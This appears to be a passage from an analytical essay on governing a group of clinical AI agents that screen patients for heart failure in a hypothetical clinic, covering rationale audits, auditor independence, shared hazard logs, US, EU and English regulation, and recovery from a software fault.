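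To find omissions, a human must read the full record. The clinic could choose ten flagged patients at random each month. A clinician who has not seen the rationales reads each patient's full record and lists the important facts, and someone compares each list with the rationale. At half an hour per record, this takes five hours a month. Ten records are enough to reveal a common problem. If a quarter of rationales omitted something important, as in the Stanford pilot, the chance of finding no omission in ten would be about 6%. Ten records are too few to find a rare problem, so the clinic should combine the results over several months.

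A case needs a full reading, whether or not it is in the sample, if the rationale makes a claim that would change the next step in care and the auditor cannot find it in the record. The auditor's search may have missed the relevant note. A case also needs a full reading if the rationale may have contributed to harm, or if a faithfulness test shows that the score depends on something the rationale plays down or leaves out.

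Faithfulness tests need little clinical time once software can locate each finding in the table of facts. The clinic could test 20 patients a month, half of them with scores between 55 and 65. Scoring five altered copies and one unaltered copy of each patient's record five times each would take 600 runs, fewer than the agent performs in a normal week. Patients just below the threshold have no rationale, but the tests can still show which findings kept their scores down. A clinician should look over the altered records, since software may not detect when deleting a finding leaves a record that makes no medical sense.

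### Why the auditor needs a different model

An auditor that runs on the same model as the second agent is likely to share its mistakes. In VeriFact, one Llama model wrote the AI accounts, split them into claims and judged the claims. In MedAgentAudit, the auditor ran on Gemini-3-Flash, one of the models under audit. Both studies compared the auditor's verdicts with human experts' verdicts, which would expose many shared errors, but a clinic will have no human verdict on most of its claims. Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a judge from a different model family.

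A model may also favor its own writing. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* raises this concern about its own automated judge. A physician checked the judge's verdicts without knowing whether a person or the AI had made each diagnosis. For the 37 patients with diagnoses from both, the check found no sign that the judge favored either, but there were too few disagreements to detect a small bias.

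Using several models can help further. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which covered cancer research papers, fewer hallucinations went undetected as more models checked each fact. Agreement with experts was highest (kappa 0.67) when the researchers accepted a fact only if four of five models supported it. A stricter rule like this will also reject more true claims, which takes up clinicians' time.

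Before choosing an auditor, the invented clinic can test each candidate on 100 false claims that clinicians have found in the second agent's rationales, mixed with 100 true ones. The best candidate catches the most false claims without flagging too many true ones, even if another scores higher on a public benchmark.

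## Governing agents that share one risk

Hospitals usually approve, measure and buy agents one at a time, but a missed or wrong referral is a failure of the whole workflow. A clinic can test each agent thoroughly and still have nobody responsible for whether patients with heart failure get referred. Under shared governance, all agents that contribute to the same possible harm share an owner, a hazard log (a running list of what could go wrong and what the clinic does about it), an evidence standard, a procedure for changes and a rule for stopping.

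### A change that passes every test

Suppose the invented clinic's screening team lowers the threshold from 60 to 52 to catch more patients, and flags rise from 50 to 100 a week. The clinician needs three minutes to read a record but ten for a full decision, which includes a provisional judgment, a check of the citations and a written reason. The clinician's hours stay the same, so the time per flagged patient falls from ten minutes to five.

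Assume that with ten minutes the clinician refers about 90% of the flagged patients who have heart failure and 10% of those who don't, and that with five minutes these rates become 71% and 30%. A week then looks like this:

| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Minutes per flagged patient | 10 | 5 |
| Patients with heart failure flagged | 31 | 38 |
| Patients with heart failure referred | 28 | 27 |
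| Patients with heart failure missed | 22 | 23 |
| Patients without heart failure referred | 2 | 19 |

The screening agent's sensitivity has risen from 62% to 76%, and its specificity, at 93%, is still above the team's target of 90%. About one claim in ten in the rationales is wrong, as before, so the second agent passes its tests too. Yet the workflow as a whole has become slightly worse at finding heart failure and sends 17 more people a week to a specialist they don't need. The reason is that two rates multiply:

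workflow sensitivity = agent's sensitivity × share of flagged cases the clinician refers

Lowering the threshold changed the share of patients with heart failure who are both flagged and referred from 0.62 × 0.90 = 56% to 0.76 × 0.71 = 54%. The lower threshold increases this share only if the clinician refers more than about 74% of the flagged patients who have heart failure.

The clinician's rates are invented. A hurried clinician might instead follow nearly every flag, which would find more patients but also lead to many more needless referrals. Tests of the agents alone would not show either effect of haste.

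The change also shifts the apparent blame from the agent to the clinician. At the old threshold, 19 of the 22 missed patients had no flag, and the clinician passed over the other three despite a flag. At the new threshold, 12 of the 23 missed patients had no flag, and the clinician passed over the other 11. If managers track the agent and the clinician separately, it will look as if the agent has improved and the clinician has got worse. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on teams of people and AI systems in which people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got credit for successes.

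### Grouping agents by possible harm

The hypothetical clinic first has to know which agents share a risk. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, recommends a central, searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that records each tool's purpose, intended users and accountable person. The clinic could add a column for the harms each agent could contribute to. To fill in that column, someone would ask of each agent whether a fault in it alone could change who gets referred, or when.

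| Agent | How it could affect a heart-failure referral | In the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening agent | Gives a score that is too low or too high | Yes |
| Second agent | Omits or invents a finding in the rationale | Yes |
| Auditor | Clears an invented finding | Yes |
| Agent that drafts visit notes | Leaves out "breathless", so the screening agent never reads it | Yes |
| Appointment agent | Books the heart scan too late | Yes |
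| Billing agent | Adds an outdated diagnosis to the problem list | Only if it can write to the record |

The last row is easy to overlook. Any agent that writes to the problem list can affect the screening, because an outdated entry can raise a patient's score, as in the earlier faithfulness test. The clinic therefore has to trace what each agent writes as well as what it reads. One agent can belong to several groups. The note-drafting agent, for example, could also contribute to a prescribing error.

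### What the group shares

The group needs one accountable clinical owner, perhaps a cardiologist. At Duke Health, according to Joyce and colleagues, each AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. The white paper assigns accountability for each tool separately, although it also warns against "fragmented, tool-by-tool oversight". A clinic can keep those roles and give one person authority over the whole group. That person must control both the threshold and the clinician's review hours, because otherwise they would be accountable for the 23 missed patients without being able to do much about them.

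The white paper also recommends that a separate team oversee the people who run a tool, with no shared members if possible. The invented clinic has only one clinician, so its overseer would have to be an outsider, such as a doctor from a neighbouring clinic.

A common evidence standard requires everyone to test against the same definition of heart failure, on the same local patients, and to report workflow sensitivity alongside each agent's own results. If two suppliers each choose their own test patients, both can report good figures without showing how their agents work together.

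Any change to the model, its instructions, the threshold, the record format or the clinician's hours should trigger a joint retest. The first step is to compare the reading time the flags require with the hours the clinician has, which takes a minute. A hundred flags at ten minutes each need almost 17 hours a week, and the clinician has a little over eight, so the owner can see the problem before anyone runs a test. Measuring the effect on the clinician takes far longer. For a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 71% in the share of cases referred, the clinician would need to read about 70 old heart-failure records at each reading speed, which takes about 17.5 hours even without any healthy patients' records.

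Some hospitals already have a suitable body for such decisions. At ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, a change board reviews a system's configuration, deployment, hazard log and safety events together, according to the trust's *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022). The board must include a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician responsible for the safety of the organisation's digital systems. A clinic could use the same kind of board to oversee a group of agents.

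The clinic's audit logs should use the same case number across agents, so that the owner can find all patients a given version scored between two dates. The remedies Xie and colleagues collected include keeping messages between agents in plain language, so that people can read them later, and securing the logs cryptographically against tampering. The logs contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the patient record.

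### When to stop the workflow

The owner also needs authority to stop the whole workflow at once, because switching off only the second agent would leave the clinician with scores and no reasons. But stopping the workflow could disrupt the 28 correct referrals it normally leads to each week. Joyce and colleagues recommend that health systems prepare a substitute workflow in advance. For the invented clinic, this could be ordinary software that lists every patient with a raised NT-proBNP, or with swollen ankles and a past heart attack.

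The threshold for a stop rule is hard to choose. Suppose the clinic stops the workflow if it finds six or more missed cases in its weekly sample of 150 unflagged records. At the usual miss rate of 2%, the rule would trigger by chance in about 8% of weeks. If the agent became useless, so that 5% of unflagged patients had heart failure, the rule would trigger in only about three weeks out of four. The clinic also needs faster signals, such as a sudden change in the number of flags or in the share of records without a readable blood test. One confirmed case of serious harm from a software fault should be enough to stop the workflow, regardless of the weekly count.

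### A hazard-log entry

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' hazard logs to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. For the threshold change, the invented clinic's log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | HF-03: a patient with heart failure gets no referral |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, emergency admission or death |
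| Who and what can contribute | Screening agent, second agent, auditor, note-drafting agent, reviewing clinician |
| Cause | Threshold lowered from 60 to 52 without more review time |
| Controls now in place | Weekly sample of unflagged records; clinician records a judgment before seeing the score |
| Risk with those controls | Severity major; about 23 patients missed a week |
| New controls | Threshold stays at 60 until the clinic adds 8 hours 20 minutes of review a week; software blocks threshold changes without the owner's approval |
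| Risk after the new controls | Severity major; about 22 missed a week at threshold 60, and about 16 at 52 once the hours are in place |
| Evidence | Estimated from past results; timed test on old records still to do |
| Owner | Clinical lead for heart failure |
| Retest when | Any model, instruction, threshold, record format or staffing changes |
| Stop when | Six misses in a weekly sample, or one serious harm from a software fault |
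| Version | 4, 5 October 2026, open |

The figure of 16 is based on the assumption that a clinician with ten minutes per patient would again refer 90% of the 38 flagged cases. The lower threshold is therefore a good idea if the clinic pays for that time. A separate entry should cover needless referrals, which have different causes and controls.

The entry states its two risk levels in full because the terms in NHS England's template are not used consistently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) finds that people interpret "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" in many different ways. If one team rates a hazard before any controls and another rates it with the clinician's review included, nobody can compare the ratings.

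People who control money also need to see the hazard log. RDaSH, another NHS trust, includes every safety case with an active hazard log in its risk register, so senior managers can see hazards such as HF-03, which the screening team cannot fix because it does not set the clinician's hours.

### Who remains responsible for what

Pooled ownership of a risk could let each supplier blame the others. Xie and colleagues found that errors passing through several agents can be impossible to trace to one component, which already makes liability hard to assign. A joint hazard log could make this worse if it replaced the suppliers' own obligations.

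It doesn't have to. Each agent's maker should still:

- test its own agent, and disclose on which patients and where it performs poorly;
- state what the agent is for and what data it needs;
- announce changes in advance, and let the clinic delay them or return to the previous version;
- provide logs, investigate faults and correct them;
- meet its own legal duties.

The white paper makes similar demands on suppliers, including clear notice of version changes that may affect patient safety. The clinic is responsible for how the agents work together with its staff and patients. No supplier can test that alone, since the screening agent's maker does not know how much time the clinician has. The contracts should set out this division of responsibility, because an owner without a right to a supplier's logs or old versions can do little to fulfil their part.

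Central review can also be slow, and delay harms patients. Once the clinic has added the review hours, the lower threshold would lead to six more correct referrals a week, so a four-week approval would cost 24 of them. Bryan Health, an American health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, has a working group decide which proposed tools need a full review by all five of its specialist groups. The invented clinic could sort changes in a similar way:

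| Effect on 500 stored records | Test | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| No more differences than between two runs of the old version | Automatic comparison only | The agent's own team, which informs the owner |
| A few more flags or findings change | A clinician reads the changed cases | The owner |
| Many change, or the clinic changes a model, threshold or data source | Joint retest, including the clinician's decisions | The owner and the outside reviewer |

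The clinic should sort changes by their measured effect, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as the revised instructions in the cognitive-concerns study showed. Any staff member should be able to restore the last good version immediately, and the owner should review that decision afterwards.

Governing agents together has no benefit when they cannot contribute to the same harm. An agent that sorts IT requests, for example, should not need a cardiologist's approval. If it runs on the same model as the screening agent, both teams need to hear about updates to that model, but they don't need to retest together. A governance group covering every agent in the hospital would be slow, and most of its discussions would be irrelevant to most of its members.

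### Whether it reduces harm

There is very little evidence that such governance prevents harm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reviewed 58 sources, only 12 of which concerned agents in the strict sense. They propose risk monitoring, escalation to humans and a clear allocation of responsibility, but say their framework still needs testing in healthcare organisations. Xie and colleagues collected remedies from 21 articles, eight of which were reviews, and did no quantitative analysis. The Duke white paper, based on a workshop and conversations with people in the field, describes what some health systems do but does not measure whether those practices reduce harm to patients.

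NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* credits those standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks over 15 years, but gives no comparison with organisations that did not follow them. The argument for shared governance therefore rests mainly on examples like the threshold change. These examples show that separate tests can miss a fault, but not how often this happens or how often a joint review would catch it.

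Counting incident reports would not show whether shared governance works. As Joyce and colleagues point out, patients usually can't see that an AI tool took part in their care, so they seldom report its errors, and a good reporting system may increase the number of reports. It would be better to plant the same faults in groups of agents with and without shared governance and measure how quickly each hospital finds them. A hospital with several groups could also introduce shared governance one group at a time, in random order, and compare missed referrals.

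### The American exemption and the clinician's review

In the United States, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance contains recommendations and generally creates no enforceable duties of its own, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify for the exemption, software must:

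1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as the tracing of a heartbeat;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines;
3. support a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

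The invented clinic's screening agent reads notes and single blood-test results, so it probably meets the first two criteria. The third is less certain, because a score for one disease looks like a specific diagnostic output. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single output if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test closely related to NT-proBNP. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

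That limit concerns time, because a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA notes that automation bias also increases in such situations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. Heart-failure screening is not urgent in this sense, but in its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time to study the basis for the recommendation. That assumption is less safe in a clinic that halves the review time.

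The exemption for a score like the invented clinic's therefore depends largely on the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the software's purpose and the data it requires, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. In one FDA example, software suggests next steps after a mammogram, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the suggestions. The FDA still treats the software as a device, partly because clinicians cannot tell which key variables influenced the recommendations.

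The guidance does not discuss invented rationales, but its reasoning suggests that they undermine the fourth criterion. If the second agent cites a heart scan that never took place, the clinician reviews a basis that doesn't exist, whereas a missing explanation would have been obvious. Even a rationale supported by sources may not satisfy the criterion. The rationale for the woman with the old atrial fibrillation entry was well sourced but did not show the variable that mattered most, much as in the mammogram example.

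A maker could reply that the legal test is what the software is *intended* to do, so software that occasionally hallucinates is defective but still qualifies. This defense is reasonable for a rare error but weak if the second agent has no information about what produced the score, because then the design gives the clinician no reliable account of the score for any patient. The maker would have a better case if it displayed the findings that most affected the score in tests and labeled the rationale as a summary of the record. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis for the score in practice.

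When an agent's score filters patients, the clinician sees no recommendation for the 950 it doesn't flag and so has nothing to review for them. None of the FDA's examples covers such a filter, but it is hard to see how its maker could claim that it never replaces a clinician's judgment.

The FDA applies the criteria to each software function. If one company sells the score and another sells the rationale, the score may need the rationale to meet the fourth criterion, while the rationale may qualify on its own as a record summary. Either company could change its agent without knowing that the other's legal position depended on it. Software that fails a criterion becomes subject to the FDA's rules for devices, which can include review before sale, but failing does not make it illegal. Joyce and colleagues add that the rules for tools hospitals build themselves remain unclear.

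### The rules in the European Union and England

The European Union has no similar exemption for software that clinicians can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body must assess devices in these classes, and this requirement normally makes AI software "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Li and colleagues note that data-protection law also applies.

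An amending law in force since 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the European Commission's original proposal, the later date was for AI in products such as medical devices, so it is probably the relevant one for the invented clinic's supplier. The device rules already apply. Once the postponed duties take effect, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This legal stop rule applies to only one system at a time.

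In England, the safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both require clinical risk management, and DCB0129 also requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS guidance for adopters, an organisation that adopts a product must check that its developer complies with DCB0129 and carry out its own risk assessment. The guidance advises against adopting technology that does not meet the standards. Under this arrangement, the supplier keeps its own duties while the organisation takes responsibility for the product where it is used.

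NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes DCB0160 as mandatory for NHS organisations, but NHS England says organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the DCB standards, which date from 2018. Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 created a duty to comply and allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. Makers of medical devices must also manage risks to patients, users and the environment, usually under ISO 14971, so a supplier may need two sets of safety documents.

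NHS England believes the current standards do not adequately cover AI. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them identified gaps, including AI governance and complex interactions between systems, where a workflow of several agents can fail. Participants also widely supported stricter requirements for higher-risk products. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, as NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* had announced.

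### When a fault comes to light

Suppose the supplier updates the screening agent, and the new version misreads the units of some blood tests. Some laboratories report NT-proBNP in picomoles per litre instead of nanograms per litre. A raised level of 940 ng/L is 111 pmol/L, which looks normal if the agent reads it as 111 ng/L. The clinic discovers the fault after two weeks, by which time the agent has screened 2,000 patients and left about 1,900 unflagged.

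About 100 of the 2,000 patients would have heart failure. The working version would have flagged 62 of them, but suppose the faulty version flagged only 40, along with 60 healthy patients. The total number of flags was the same as usual, so it raised no alarm. Of the unflagged patients, 60 (about 3%) had heart failure, and a rule that triggers an alarm at six misses in a sample of 150 unflagged patients had only about a one-in-three chance of being triggered each week. A retest before the update, with at least one record in each unit, would have caught the fault immediately.

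The owner stops the workflow, starts the substitute and preserves the logs. The supplier needs to know at once, because other clinics may be using the same version. Joyce and colleagues describe a process at Duke Health that adds an AI flag to the ordinary safety report form. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then investigate flagged events with the tool's owners, and the reviewer also records events that harmed no patient.

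At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,900 records would take almost 317 hours. The clinic has to set an order, based on two things:

priority = chance that the patient has heart failure × harm from further delay

The first patients to contact are those with signs of urgent illness, such as breathlessness at rest or a very high NT-proBNP. Ordinary software that uses the correct units should find them, so that the search does not depend on any agent. Patients who have since died or gone into hospital need a separate investigation, because the fault may already have harmed them.

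For everyone else, the clinic runs the last good version on the stored copies of their records. Using the earlier figures for the different thresholds, the 1,900 patients would divide roughly like this:

| Order | Score from the last good version | Patients | With heart failure | Hours to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 or more | 35 | 22 | 6 |
| 2 | 52 to 59 | 100 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 to 51 | 270 | 14 | 45 |
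| 4 | Below 40 | 1,495 | 10 | 249 |

The first group contains the 35 patients who lost a flag because of the fault. The clinician can review them all in a day and would find more than a third of the missed cases. The working version would not have flagged patients in the other groups either, so strictly speaking the fault did not harm them. The clinic should still review the second group, where about one patient in seven has heart failure, and a random sample of the other two. If the sample contains more cases than expected, the "last good version" may have had the same fault.

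The 100 flagged patients also need attention, because a rationale that described a raised blood test as normal could have led the clinician not to refer someone with heart failure. Software can search the rationales for misread results, and the clinician should review the affected patients along with the first group. Some of the 60 healthy patients may have appointments they don't need. Staff should also correct any letter or note that repeats a wrong result.

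The re-run is possible only if the clinic kept copies of the records and the supplier still offers the old version. Some suppliers withdraw old models, so the contract should guarantee access for a fixed period. Before the owner restarts the workflow, the corrected version must pass a joint retest that includes results in both units. Those records become part of every later retest.
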